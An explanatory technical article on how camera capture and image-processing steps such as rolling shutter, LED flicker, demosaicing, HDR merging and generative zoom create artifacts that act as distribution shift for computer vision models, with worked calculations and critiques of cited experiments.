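# Camera and image-processing artifacts as a natural source of distribution shift

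## How a scene becomes an image, and where artifacts enter

An artifact is a feature of an image that came from capture or processing rather than from the scene. Examples include propeller blades that look bent in a phone video, a faint second copy of someone who walked through a night shot, and blocky patches in a picture that has been compressed too many times. Computer vision models learn from large collections of pictures to name, locate or describe what an image shows, and some of the images they receive in use have these artifacts. A model can therefore give a wrong answer about a picture even when the camera worked properly and nobody tampered with the image.

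Researchers treat camera and image-processing artifacts as a source of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in a model's training set and the inputs it receives in use. Part of the problem is that camera makers design for human eyes, and their choices may not suit a model. An image signal processor (ISP) is the hardware or software that turns raw sensor readings into a viewable picture. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) describes its stages as a way to make images more palatable for human vision.

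We can see where artifacts come from by following one photograph. Suppose someone uses a phone to photograph a dog running across a lawn at dusk, and a classifier has to identify the animal.

### From light to raw values

The phone first sets the exposure, which depends on three controls. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) describe the drawbacks of each in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. A longer shutter time lets in more light but blurs whatever moves. A wider aperture (the lens opening) also lets in more light but narrows the range of distances in focus. A higher ISO setting amplifies the signal and tends to add noise. At a shutter time of 1/50 second, a dog running at 5 meters per second moves 10 centimeters, enough to blur its legs.

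Phones have little room to avoid these problems. Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021), most of them at Google, estimate in their survey *Mobile Computational Photography* that a phone's small aperture collects about a hundredth as much light as a typical DSLR's. Most phones also cannot change their aperture. At dusk, their photos are therefore likely to show motion blur and grain. Too much light causes a different artifact, because once a pixel holds all the charge it can, anything brighter comes out the same flat white.

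Most phone sensors have a rolling shutter, which exposes rows one after another rather than all at once, as a global shutter does. Each row captures a slightly later moment than the one before, so fast-moving objects appear to lean or bend and flickering lamps leave stripes in the image.

Each pixel on a camera sensor records the brightness of only one color, because a color filter covers it. The filters usually follow the Bayer pattern, with two green, one red and one blue in every block of four pixels. A typical phone sensor distinguishes 1,024 brightness levels, while a DSLR distinguishes 4,096 to 16,384. These raw values need processing before they form a picture. The ISP subtracts the small signal that the sensor gives off even in total darkness, fills in defective pixels from their neighbors, and brightens the corners, where less light arrives. Errors in these corrections leave stray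 dots or dark corners.

### Inside the image signal processor

*Toward Efficient Deep Blind RAW Image Restoration* (2024) writes the core of a conventional ISP as a set of nested functions. In words:

picture = tone mapping ( color correction ( white balance ( demosaicing ( raw values ) ) ) )

Each function works on the output of the one inside it, so an early error travels outward through all the rest.

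Demosaicing estimates the two missing colors at every pixel from the surrounding pixels. Delbracio and colleagues joke that two thirds of the image "is made up". Most of the estimates are close to the colors in the scene, so an estimated value is not in itself an artifact. Artifacts appear where the estimate fails, typically as colored fringes on patterns too fine for the filter grid, such as a wire fence behind the dog.

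White balance divides each color channel by an estimate of the color of the light. A wrong estimate tints the whole picture, so a white dog under a street lamp turns orange. Color correction then converts the sensor's color values into a standard color space, and manufacturers adjust the result to taste. According to Delbracio and colleagues, some manufacturers sell the same camera with different color settings in different regions, with slightly more vivid pictures in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. Two otherwise identical phones sold in different regions can therefore give a model different pixel values for the same dog.

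Tone mapping compresses the sensor's 10 to 14 bits per value into the 8 to 10 bits of an ordinary image file. Neighboring shades merge, which can create bands in a smooth sky or erase the detail in a black dog's fur. Noise reduction averages similar pixels, and too much of it removes fine texture. Different makers apply it at different points in the chain. Sharpening does the opposite and can add bright outlines to edges that had none in the scene.

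Processing is limited by the electrical signal the sensor generated, as Baek and colleagues point out. If the exposure smeared the dog's legs, no later stage can check what they looked like. It can only leave them smeared or replace them with plausible legs.

### Several frames, one photograph

A modern phone usually captures a burst of frames, aligns them and merges them. Merging lowers noise, and HDR merging also combines exposures of different brightness into one high-dynamic-range image. If a dog moves between frames, the merged image may show ghosting, a faint or partial copy of the dog. Panorama stitching joins overlapping photographs along a seam, the line where pixels from one photograph meet those from another. A dog that walks while the camera sweeps across the scene can appear twice or lose its back half.

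Some phones now add a generative step. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* explains that for long zoom, the phone runs a diffusion model (a type of image generator) that takes the few shapes and colors available and "fills in the rest of the missing information". The resulting artifact is detail that isn't in the scene. When Bhutani (2026), in *The Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom is ridiculous*, tested the successor phone on a distant building, the zoomed image showed a faint pattern in the window panes, but the real panes had no such pattern on closer inspection.

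### From the file to the model's input

The phone usually saves the result as a JPEG, which discards fine detail separately in each block of 8 by 8 pixels and can leave a visible block pattern. Software then has to decode the file back into pixels before a model can use it. *SysNoise* (2023) found that common software libraries decode the same JPEG into slightly different pixel values, partly because some use faster, approximate arithmetic.

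The last step is resizing. Many image classifiers take an input of 224 by 224 pixels, so resizing a 12-megapixel photograph leaves about one pixel for every 240 the camera saved. Depending on the method, edges turn jagged, fine patterns turn into false stripes, or small objects disappear.

Where an artifact arises in this chain affects how researchers can study it. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) separates acquisition parameters, which are fixed at capture (camera model, exposure, aperture), from processing parameters, which anyone can change afterwards (compression, sharpening, resizing). Researchers can easily recompress an existing dataset to study processing. To study acquisition, Ramos and colleagues had to collect new photographs, because the shutter speed of an old one cannot be changed. These included 730 pairs of the same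 subject from an older digital camera and a smartphone.

### Distribution shift and covariate shift

X denotes an image and Y its correct label. P(X) describes how often each kind of image occurs, and P(Y|X) gives the probability of each label for a given image. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution of X and Y is different in use than it was in the model's training set.

That definition is too loose to work with unless we also assume that something stays fixed. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives an extreme case in which the images stay exactly the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. No one could detect the change from the images or prepare a model for it. Covariate shift is the assumption that P(X) changes while P(Y|X) does not. The textbook's example is a model that learns cats and dogs from photographs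 and then has to classify cartoons.

The blurred dog fits this definition well. Suppose 2 percent of the training images have motion blur, but 20 percent of the images in use do, because the phone's owner likes to photograph at dusk. P(X) has changed, but P(Y|X) has not, because a blurred dog is still a dog. Other shifts unrelated to the camera can happen at the same time. If the owner moves to a street full of cats, the share of each label changes, which the textbook calls label shift. If people start using a word for a different set of things, that is concept shift.

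A standard correction for covariate shift weights each training image by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training. With the numbers above, each blurred image counts 0.20 / 0.02 = 10 times and each sharp one 0.80 / 0.98, or about 0.82 times. The method requires that every kind of image that occurs in use had some chance of occurring in training, and artifacts can easily break this condition. If the training set held no blurred images, the ratio for them divides by zero, and there are no blurred images to reweight.

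Whether an artifact counts as a distribution shift depends on the training set as much as on the camera. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that blur and JPEG artifacts no longer count as shifts for models trained on huge collections of web images, because those collections already contain plenty of both. Common artifacts do seem to be familiar to such models, but their frequency can still shift, since a camera on a moving vehicle may produce a much higher proportion of blurred images than the web contains.

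Researchers now apply the same vocabulary to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), for example, describes "sensor-level covariate shifts" caused by lighting and camera settings.

### Lost information and false composition

The blurred dog is a convenient example because the image still supports its label. With enough blur, the picture could show a dog, a fox or a cushion, and it would no longer support the label "dog" even though the scene contained one. Baek and colleagues found that some of their own test photographs, taken with extreme camera settings, had lost essential visual features in this way. Heavy noise, clipped highlights and block patterns also remove information, and viewers can usually recognize the result as damage.

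Other artifacts add sharp detail that was never in the scene. Hofer and Böhme (2024) show both kinds in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*. They compressed a photograph containing a row of small digits, 2264-7668, in two ways, each time from 4.1 megabytes to just under 160 kilobytes. JPEG made the digits hard to read. A neural compression method, which uses a generative network to rebuild the picture, produced crisp digits that read 2254-7664. Google's text recognition software also read the wrong number. Hofer and Böhme call such changes of meaning miscompressions, and they note that JPEG's ugliness was useful because it discouraged people from trusting the digits.

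Software can compose a false image without generative AI. *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* describes how the computer scientist Kriesel noticed in 2013 that a scanned construction plan gave one room an area of about 22 square meters and a clearly larger room next to it 14. To save space, the scanner's software stored one copy of image patches it matched as identical and reused that copy across the page, but it sometimes matched patches that were different. In a cost table, a 65 became a clean 85 with no visible sign of the change, and someone caught the error only because the figures should have been in ascending order.

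Some composed pictures contain no invented pixels. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* describes a group-photo mode that analyzes up to 150 frames and, when no single frame shows everyone at their best, blends several into one picture. Every smile in that picture may be real, even though the smiles never all occurred at the same moment.

In these cases "the correct label" is ambiguous, because it can refer to the scene or to the picture. For example, a model might be shown the panorama in which one dog appears twice and asked how many dogs there are. If Y refers to the scene, the answer is one. Two dogs in an ordinary photograph mean there were two dogs in the scene, but in a stitched panorama that is sometimes false, so P(Y|X) has changed and this is not covariate shift. If Y refers to the picture, the answer is two, P(Y|X) is unchanged, and only P(X) has shifted.

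Whether to label the picture or the scene depends on the purpose. Someone searching a photo library for pictures of two dogs wants the picture's label, while someone counting strays wants the scene's. The choice affects what counts as a model failure. A model that answers "85" for Kriesel's cost table has read the image correctly, and more training in reading digits would not make it answer "65", though evidence from outside the digit, such as the order of the numbers in the column, could.

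The two categories overlap. A rolling shutter can give a propeller a sharp but false shape, yet it is still recognizable as a propeller. Generative enhancement can also destroy information while making a picture more attractive. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) shows a dark photograph that looked better after processing, but the QR code in it stopped working. The paper judges most of the detail that phones currently invent to be harmless, mainly crisper edges and texture. A dog with invented fur, for example, still looks like a dog. Invented detail is dangerous when it changes small features that carry meaning. In another of the paper's examples, AI zoom turned the R and M on a license plate into A and N.

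### Natural adversarial examples

A natural adversarial example is an unmodified image that models misclassify. Attackers design ordinary adversarial examples to make a model fail, whereas natural ones are adversarial only in how researchers choose them, usually by selecting for model errors.

The term's current meaning comes largely from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), for which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded large numbers of photographs, discarded those that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, classified correctly, and picked clear images from the rest by hand. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) had used "natural adversarial image" more narrowly, to mean a misclassified image that an imperceptible change would correct.

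An image is "unmodified" if no one altered it to test a model. The ISP processing that every phone photograph goes through doesn't count. A picture with ghosting or a bad seam can therefore be a natural adversarial example, and so can a flawless photograph of a dragonfly against an unusual background. The category includes any unmodified image that a model gets wrong, whatever the cause, so a collection of such images does not by itself show how many of the errors came from the camera.

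## Rolling shutter and flickering lights

How much a rolling shutter distorts a moving object depends on the object's speed and on how quickly the sensor reads its rows. If the sensor starts a frame at time t0 and moves on to the next row after a time τ, it reads row r at

t = t0 + r × τ

By the time the sensor reads row r, an object moving sideways at speed v has traveled v × r × τ, so each row shows it slightly farther along than the row above. A camera that reads 1,080 rows in 1/30 second spends about 31 microseconds on each. Someone walking briskly, at 2 meters per second, moves 6.7 centimeters while the sensor reads the whole frame. If the person fills only a third of the rows, the feet appear 2.2 centimeters too far forward relative to the head, a lean of less than one degree. A car at 20 meters per second moves ten times as far in the same time, and its lean is easy to see.

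Exposure time does not appear in the formula. The timing diagram in *RnGCam* (2025) shows that every row is exposed for the same length of time, starting microseconds after the row above. A shorter exposure therefore reduces blur but does not change the lean, which only a faster readout can reduce.

### Skew, wobble and bent propellers

The sideways lean is called skew. It also appears when the camera moves and the scene stands still. If the camera turns, everything leans by a similar amount. If it travels past the scene, nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so a lamppost leans more than the building behind it. This distortion can appear in street panoramas shot from a moving car. Vertical motion changes an object's apparent height, stretching a falling ball and squashing a rising one. The falling ball moves in the same direction as the readout, so its lower edge has dropped farther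 by the time the sensor reaches it.

Vibration produces wobble, or the "jello effect". If a drone's motors shake the camera from side to side 120 times a second, the camera swings back and forth four times during a 1/30-second readout, and a straight pole appears to have four waves.

Propellers look bent in images because their blades change direction during the readout. Suppose a propeller turns 30 times a second, or once per frame. Each row records where the blades cross it when that row is read. The propeller turns another third of a degree before the next row is read, so the recorded positions form a curve instead of a straight line. A blade moving down with the readout stays close to the row being read and looks thick. The readout can cross the same blade more than once when the blade is moving up, which makes extra blades appear in the image.

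### Pedestrian detectors

Hu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Roll*, tested how much rolling shutter affects detectors, models that draw a box around each pedestrian. Existing rolling-shutter datasets had no pairs of images that differed only in the shutter, so the team rendered city streets in a game engine at 32,400 frames per second. The first of every 1,080 frames served as the global-shutter image. For the rolling-shutter image, they took each row from a successive frame, working from top to bottom. They trained and tested two detectors, YOLOv8 and DETR, on 1,000 images of each kind.

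Their score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and counts a detection as correct only if the predicted box overlaps the labeled one enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The loose score requires an overlap of 0.5, and the strict score averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Pedestrians | Detector | Loose score, global / rolling | Strict score, global / rolling |
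|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 m/s | YOLOv8 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.60 / 0.44 |
| Up to 2 m/s | DETR | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.40 / 0.28 |
| Ten times faster | YOLOv8 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.72 / 0.59 |
| Ten times faster | DETR | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.53 / 0.48 |

Hu and colleagues concluded that a system that only has to find pedestrians may not need to correct for rolling shutter, but that the distortion makes it harder to place boxes precisely. The second claim is doubtful, because there is hardly any distortion at walking speed. The average box in the slow global-shutter set covers 10,847 square pixels, or about 66 by 165 pixels if a pedestrian is two and a half times as tall as wide. The sensor reads 165 rows in 5 milliseconds, during which the fastest walkers move one centimeter, or about one pixel at that scale. A box one pixel too wide still has an intersection over union of more than 0.98 with the correct one.

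The labels differed far more than that. The game engine generated the global-shutter boxes automatically, but people drew the rolling-shutter boxes by hand. The hand-drawn boxes in the slow set were on average 29 percent smaller, which the paper attributes to the labeling. A constant difference in size would do little harm, since each detector was trained on the same kind of box it later had to predict. Inconsistent boxes would do more harm, because a detector can't predict where an annotator happened to put an edge, and the strict score penalizes errors of a few pixels.

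The results for fast pedestrians are also evidence against distortion as the main cause. At ten times the speed, the lean grows to about ten pixels, so the gap in strict scores should have widened, but it narrowed from 0.16 to 0.13 for YOLOv8 and from 0.12 to 0.05 for DETR. In those sets, the hand-drawn boxes were only 4 percent smaller than the automatic ones. The comparison is confounded, though, because the fast pedestrians were probably closer to the camera, which makes detection easier.

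A version of YOLOv8 trained only on COCO, a standard collection of photographs labeled by people, gave an odder result. Its loose score was 0.67 on the slow rolling-shutter images and 0.12 on the slow global-shutter ones. A one-pixel lean cannot make a detector five times better, so the two sets must differ in something besides the shutter. Labeling is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one, since the same model scored 0.05 on both fast sets.

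The experiment also tested distribution shift directly, on a mixture of slow and fast pedestrians. YOLOv8 reached a loose score of 0.82 on rolling-shutter images when trained on rolling-shutter images, and 0.63 when trained on global-shutter ones. The labeling problem is worse here, because the second model learned from automatic boxes but was scored against hand-drawn ones. Some of the drop may well come from the shutter, but measuring how much would require labeling both sets in the same way.

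### Measurements on real cameras

Later work with real cameras has measured errors in position estimates rather than in detection. In *Sensor Configuration Matters*, Corlito, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) used recordings from a four-legged robot that carried both a global-shutter and a rolling-shutter camera over seven routes. They ran the images through software that estimates the robot's path while building a map. The average error was lower with the global shutter in all five configurations they compared. Overall, it was 1.9 meters with the global shutter and 7.0 meters with the rolling shutter.

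Those figures can't be attributed to the shutter alone. The two cameras were different products with different resolutions and frame rates (10 and 15 frames per second). In the paper's main illustration, a fast turn in an underground passage, the software matched 188 points between frames from the global-shutter camera and only 33 from the rolling-shutter camera. The caption attributes this to motion blur, which depends on exposure time and not on the order in which the sensor reads its rows. The shutter also mattered less when the robot had a laser scanner. The two cameras then gave nearly equal errors on four of the seven routes, and the rolling-shutter camera did clearly better on one.

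Meteor cameras give a cleaner example, because the error follows from the geometry. Suppose a camera takes 30 frames a second and spends the whole of each frame interval reading its rows from top to bottom. If a meteor falls by a tenth of the image height between two frames, the sensor reads it a tenth of a frame interval later in the second frame, so the two readings are 1.1 frame intervals apart. Software that assumes one interval overestimates the speed by 10 percent, and astronomers use that speed to calculate the meteor's orbit. Meteor networks correct for this. *Correction of the influence of rolling shutter detectors on determining the velocity* (2026) checked the standard correction against cameras with a liquid-crystal shutter that interrupts the exposure at regular times, and found that the correction was not sufficient for all fireballs.

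Rolling shutter therefore seems to matter most when a system measures speed, shape or position, and less when it only has to recognize an object, such as a pedestrian who appears slightly slanted.

### Correction and the artifacts it adds

A global shutter avoids the distortion altogether, but rolling-shutter sensors are cheaper and use less power, so most cameras have to rely on software.

If the camera itself moved, a motion sensor can supply the missing information. In *Single Image Rolling Shutter Removal with Diffusion Models*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) recorded a phone's gyroscope readings during each exposure. They divided the image into horizontal strips, calculated how far the phone had rotated by the time the sensor read each strip, and shifted the pixels back. This gave them 41,000 pairs of distorted and corrected images, and they used most of these to train a model that predicts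 the correction from the distorted image alone.

The gyroscope records only the camera's motion, so a cyclist slanted by their own motion in the original photograph stays slanted in the corrected one, which the model then treats as the right answer. Single images are also ambiguous, because a lamppost that looks slanted may have been distorted by the shutter or may really be slanted. Many older methods look for lines that should be straight, and they can fail in scenes that have none.

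Two consecutive frames provide more information than one. In *Rolling Shutter Inversion*, Fan, Dai and Li (2022) estimate how far each pixel moves from one frame to the next and undo a share of that motion. For example, to show the scene as it was when the sensor read row 540 of 1,080, the method moves a pixel in row 810 back by about a quarter of its frame-to-frame motion, because the sensor read that row a quarter of a frame later. Repeating this for the time at which each row was read turns two frames of 480 rows into 960 global-shutter images. The basic version assumes constant speed, and an extended one allows for constant acceleration.

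Correcting rolling shutter by moving pixels can create new artifacts. When a method shifts a person to the left, it uncovers background that the sensor may never have recorded. *Context-Aware Video Reconstruction for Rolling Shutter Cameras* (Fan, Dai and colleagues, 2022) shows that earlier methods leave black holes there, which software often hides by cropping the picture. Objects that do not move at a constant speed also get damaged edges. The paper's method uses two frames and fills many of the holes in one with content from the other, but areas that neither frame recorded stay black.

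In *Rolling Shutter Correction with Intermediate Distortion Flow Estimation*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2024) take each pixel of the corrected image and look up where it came from in the recorded one. This gives every pixel a value, whereas pushing recorded pixels to new positions can send several to one place and none to another. But where the sensor never recorded the background, the value has to come from something else in the picture.

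Whether to correct rolling shutter distortion depends on the task. If the distortion makes a pedestrian lean by one pixel, a hole or damaged edge that the correction leaves beside the legs could easily do more harm than the lean.

### Lamps that flash faster than people can see

LED lamps cause a different problem, which a global shutter doesn't solve. Their driver circuits usually control brightness by switching the lamp on and off many times a second, a technique called pulse-width modulation. The lamp looks brighter when it is on for a larger share of each cycle. *What the Flicker is going on here?* (2024) lists taillights, daytime running lights and dashboard displays among the car parts that often work this way. According to *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics* (Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues, 2021), the main restriction on designers is that the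 frequency must exceed 90 Hz so that people don't notice the flicker.

A camera with a short exposure can miss the light completely. Let f be the frequency, D the share of each cycle that is lit and E the exposure time. If the exposure starts at a random point in the cycle, the chance that it falls entirely in the dark part is

P(miss) = 1 − D − f × E

or zero if the result is negative. For a lamp that pulses at 90 Hz and is lit 30 percent of the time, a 1-millisecond exposure gives 1 − 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.61. The camera misses the lamp 61 percent of the time, and the photograph shows a lamp that is switched off. To be sure of catching a full pulse, however short, the exposure has to last one whole cycle, which is about 11 milliseconds at 90 Hz.

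Video does not necessarily help, because successive frames are not independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second starts a new frame after exactly three cycles of a 90 Hz lamp, so every frame captures the lamp at the same point in its cycle, and the lamp appears lit in all of them or none. At 90.5 Hz, that point shifts slightly from frame to frame, and the lamp disappears for about 1.2 seconds out of every 2. A car at 60 kilometers per hour travels 20 meters in that time. Wittpahl and colleagues give a similar example with lamps at 180.0 and 180.5 Hz, and warn that a flickering headlamp can be mistaken for a turn signal.

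If a flickering lamp lights a whole room or fills much of the picture, a rolling shutter records the flicker as bands, because some rows are exposed while the lamp is bright and others while it is dark. *Visible Light Communication using Led-Based AR Markers for Robot Localization* (2026) gives the height of one band as n / (2 × f × T), where n is the number of rows and f is the lamp's flicker frequency. The formula only works if T is the time the sensor takes to read all the rows, although the paper calls it the exposure time. With 1,080 rows, a 1/30-second readout and a lamp that flickers at 100 Hz, each band is 162 rows high.

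Older lamps on mains electricity also cause bands, but they flicker at a predictable frequency. In countries with a 60 Hz supply, an exposure of 8.33 milliseconds, or any multiple of it, covers whole pulses, so every row receives the same amount of light and the bands disappear. LED frequencies vary too much between products for a single exposure time to suit them all. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) shows that an attacker can also use light to cause such bands deliberately.

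### Electronic signs and traffic signals

Flicker matters most on roads, where signals depend on which lamps are lit. If an exposure misses a lamp's pulse, a red light appears unlit, and no model can be trained to recover the color from that frame. Electronic signs can fail in a less obvious way because their sections may flash out of step. A short exposure can then record digits with missing parts, so that an 8 without the lamps on its left side looks like a 3.

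Cars have had trouble reading electronic signs in field trials, but the trials do not establish that flicker is the reason. Austroads' *Infrastructure Changes to Support Automated Vehicles on Rural and Metropolitan Highways* (2019) was an audit of 25,000 kilometers of road and 8,000 signs for the road agencies of Australia and New Zealand. Chidambara Raj, Sozio and van der Velden (2020), in *Guidance and Readability Criteria for Traffic Sign Recognition Systems Reading Electronic Signs*, report that the audit's camera system often missed electronic signs, possibly because its short exposures fell between the signs' light pulses. They also report that vehicle manufacturers commonly named LED flicker as a problem, and that it appears to affect readability more than any other factor. However, many of the companies they approached would not share more than their published specifications.

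Other trials complicate this explanation. In Sydney, Transurban's *NSW partially automated vehicle trials* (2018) found that some cars had trouble reading electronic speed signs but read flashing signs more reliably than constant ones. Dron (2018) describes tests in two Melbourne tunnels where cars had little trouble with metal signs and more with electronic ones, yet the road's operator found no problem with the refresh rate. Electronic and metal signs also differ in position, size, contrast and lettering, any of which could contribute.

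Road authorities have nevertheless started to act on flicker. Austroads' *Recommended changes to physical infrastructure practices* reports broad industry support for a minimum of 200 Hz, at least for signs that drivers must obey, and experts quoted by ATSSA's *Stakeholder engagement meeting to discuss the LED flicker rate safety issue* suggested a similar figure in the United States. Australian standards already require 100 Hz for message signs and 2.5 kHz for electronic speed-limit signs. The formula above shows how much each of these would help with a lamp that is lit 30 percent of the time:

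| Refresh rate | Chance that a 1 ms exposure misses the lamp | Shortest exposure that always catches some light |
|---|---|---|
| 90 Hz | 61% | 7.8 ms |
| 100 Hz | 60% | 7.0 ms |
| 200 Hz | 50% | 3.5 ms |
| 2.5 kHz | 0% | 0.28 ms |

A 200 Hz minimum would make little difference to a camera with a 1-millisecond exposure, though it would help one that can expose for 4 milliseconds. The 2.5 kHz requirement solves the flicker problem for both. Some Australian specifications achieve the same result by requiring signs to stay visible to speed cameras at exposures of 1/2000 second.

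Old road LEDs will remain in use for a long time. AASHTO's *Machine Vision Interface with Light Emitting Diode (LED) Traffic Control Device Displays* (2020), a research proposal from the association of US state highway agencies, estimated that existing road LEDs run at roughly 60 to 240 Hz and last 5 to 25 years. The proposal had no funding when AASHTO posted it. Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026), the state's manual for signs and signals, now advises agencies that want to accommodate automated vehicles to consider the refresh rate of LED traffic signals.

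### Automotive sensors and tests

Camera makers can also lengthen the exposure. eeNews Europe's *CMOS automotive camera with LED flicker mitigation and HDR imaging* describes a sensor that exposes for longer than one cycle of any LED lamp flickering above 90 Hz. The longer exposure blurs moving objects, since a car at 30 meters per second travels 33 centimeters in 11 milliseconds, about one cycle at 90 Hz. It can also cause glare, because in daylight an ordinary pixel may fill with charge long before the exposure ends. To avoid glare, manufacturers use pixels that store the excess charge, or split pixels that take a long and a short exposure at the same time. These designs also serve high-dynamic-range imaging. Chidambara Raj and colleagues describe a software method that aligns three successive video frames and combines them to even out the flicker.

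Engineers need an agreed measure of flicker to compare such cameras. IEEE (2025) published a standard for automotive image quality that covers flicker. *Image Quality Factors*, by the camera-testing company Image Engineering, names modulation mitigation probability as its main flicker measure. This probability is the share of frames in which a lamp's recorded brightness stays within a set tolerance of the expected value.

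The expected value is hard to define. Wittpahl and colleagues tried a draft version of the measure on simulated lamps, using a lamp that was always on to set the expected brightness. A pulsed lamp lit for a tenth of each cycle never comes close to that, so a camera could record it at a constant brightness and still score zero.

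## HDR merging and AI-enhanced detail

A scene with a bright sky above a dark street often spans a wider range of brightness than a sensor can record in one exposure. Engineers measure this range in decibels, where every 20 dB is a factor of ten. *Neural Auto-Exposure for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (Onzon, Mannan and Heide, 2021) puts a typical outdoor scene at 120 dB, or 1,000,000:1. A conventional sensor records around 60 to 70 dB in a single exposure, or roughly 1,000:1 to 3,000:1.

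A phone sensor with 1,024 levels can't capture both a sky and a doorway 10,000 times darker in a single exposure. If the exposure keeps the sky just below the top level, the doorway reaches only a tenth of a level, which the sensor records as zero. An exposure 100 times longer raises the doorway to level 10, but the sky would need level 100,000, so it comes out flat white. HDR merging combines the usable parts of both exposures.

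### The merge equation

Raw sensor values are linear: twice the light gives twice the value, until the pixel is full. Dividing a value by its exposure time therefore gives an estimate of radiance, the amount of light coming from that point in the scene. The merge is a weighted average of these estimates:

L = (w1 × Z1/t1 + w2 × Z2/t2 + …) / (w1 + w2 + …)

Here Z1 is the pixel's value in the first frame, t1 is that frame's exposure time and w1 is its weight. If the camera also changes its amplification between frames, the software divides by that too, as in *Depth-guided Multi-view Exposure Bracketing for HDR Robot Vision* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026). A saturated pixel gets a weight of zero because the light exceeded the limit by an unknown amount.

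If a pixel shows a wall with a radiance of 100, the sensor records 100 and 400 for exposure times of 1 and 4. Dividing each reading by its exposure time gives 100 for both frames. If a pedestrian in a dark coat with a radiance of 20 blocks the wall for the whole second exposure, the second frame records 80, which gives 20 after division. With equal weights, the merged pixel is (100 + 20) / 2 = 60, which matches neither the wall nor the coat.

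The same thing happens at every pixel that the pedestrian covered in only one of the frames. If the two positions don't overlap, the picture contains two half-transparent pedestrians. Any area they share stays at 20, and only the edges around it are faint. With five equally weighted frames and five separate positions, each copy fades to 84, barely darker than the wall. *Learnable Exposure Fusion for Dynamic Scenes* (2018) describes the result as several instances of the same object.

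Real merges seldom use equal weights. Onzon, Mannan and Heide weight each frame by the inverse of its noise variance. If all frames have the same noise before they are divided by exposure time, a frame exposed four times as long ends up with a sixteenth of the variance and gets 16 times the weight. The pixel where the pedestrian stood during the long exposure then becomes (100 + 16 × 20) / 17, or about 25, so that copy looks almost solid. The copy from the short exposure comes out at about 95 and is barely visible.

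Saturation can bring the ghost back. If the wall is replaced by a sky with a radiance of 300, the long exposure would need level 1,200 to record it, so a sensor with 1,024 levels saturates. The short exposure does not saturate. Where the pedestrian stood during the short exposure, the long frame contains only clipped sky and gets no weight, so the merged value is exactly 20. Where the pedestrian stood during the long exposure, the merged value is (300 + 16 × 20) / 17, or about 36, which is still far darker than the sky. The merged image therefore shows two nearly solid copies of the one pedestrian.

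Starting both exposures at the same moment does not fully solve the problem, because one still lasts longer than the other. A car at 20 meters per second moves 2 centimeters during a 1-millisecond exposure and 32 centimeters during a 16-millisecond one. The merge then combines a sharp image of the car with a blurred one. LED lamps can also look different in the two exposures, since the short one may miss a pulse that the long one captures.

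### Deghosting

Deghosting methods try to prevent or remove these copies. Most choose one frame as the reference and try to make the others match it.

The obvious way to handle motion between frames is to align them before merging. Software estimates how far each part of the scene moved and shifts the other frames back to match. *HDRTransDC* (2024) calls older alignment methods nearly ineffective for large motions. As in rolling-shutter correction, shifting pixels can't recover background that a moving object hid, and *ExpoMotion* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) notes that alignment distorts these areas.

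Alignment also conflicts with the purpose of merging. Exposures that differ greatly cover a wider range of brightness, but they are harder to match because the same coat may be black in one frame and pale gray in the next. Kim and colleagues say that methods based on matching therefore use similar exposures and gain less range. Matching is hardest where the reference frame is saturated, because it has no detail there to match. *Bracketing Shows the Way* (2026), which deals with cameras on robots, identifies those areas as particularly prone to ghosting.

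A second approach is to reject whatever does not match. In the example above, the software would compare 100 with 20, decide that something had moved, and keep only the reference. It can also do this gradually. One rule moves the other frame's value toward the reference by a share

A = d² / (d² + k)

where d is the difference between the two values and k depends on the expected noise. With k = 200, the dark coat gives d = 80 and A = 0.97, and the merged pixel comes out at 98.8 instead of 60. A pale coat with a radiance of 90 gives d = 10 and A = 0.33, for a merged value of 96.7 instead of 95. The rule almost eliminates the obvious ghost but leaves most of the faint one, because a small difference could just as well be noise. Raising the sensitivity would remove more of it, at the cost of rejecting pixels that are merely noisy.

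Averaging eight frames reduces random noise by a factor of about 2.8, but a region loses that benefit when the merge rejects the other frames and keeps only the reference. A walking person can therefore look grainy in an otherwise smooth street, and a noise filter may then erase the texture of their clothes. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) add in *HaRP* that discarding misaligned pixels often loses useful information.

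If the reference frame is also saturated, falling back on it leaves a white patch. The software can accept the patch, copy from a frame in which the object was elsewhere, or generate plausible content. Copying can leave a person with a missing arm if the border of the replaced region crosses the arm. *Joint denoising and HDR for RAW video sequences* (2022) also describes methods that replace moving regions with an estimate of the static background. Removing strangers may improve a tourist's photo, but a pedestrian detector would receive a clean image of an empty road when someone was on it.

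### From HDR+ to current methods

Google's HDR+ avoided much of the alignment problem by using the same exposure for every frame. In *Burst photography for high dynamic range and low-light imaging on mobile cameras*, Hasinoff, Sharlet and colleagues (2016) captured a burst of frames, then aligned and merged them. The exposure is short enough to keep the highlights from clipping, and averaging the frames reduces noise in the shadows. In a scene lit at about 0.7 lux, an ordinary pipeline on the same phone produced an underexposed picture that turned blotchy when brightened, because heavy noise reduction had removed the detail. Merging the burst reduced the noise enough that such heavy filtering was unnecessary.

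Frames taken at equal exposure look alike, so they are much easier to match, but merging them extends the dynamic range less. If the noise is independent between frames, eight frames gain about 9 dB in the shadows, whereas three exposures spaced by factors of 16 gain 48 dB. Camera designers who need the wider range still have to match frames that look different.

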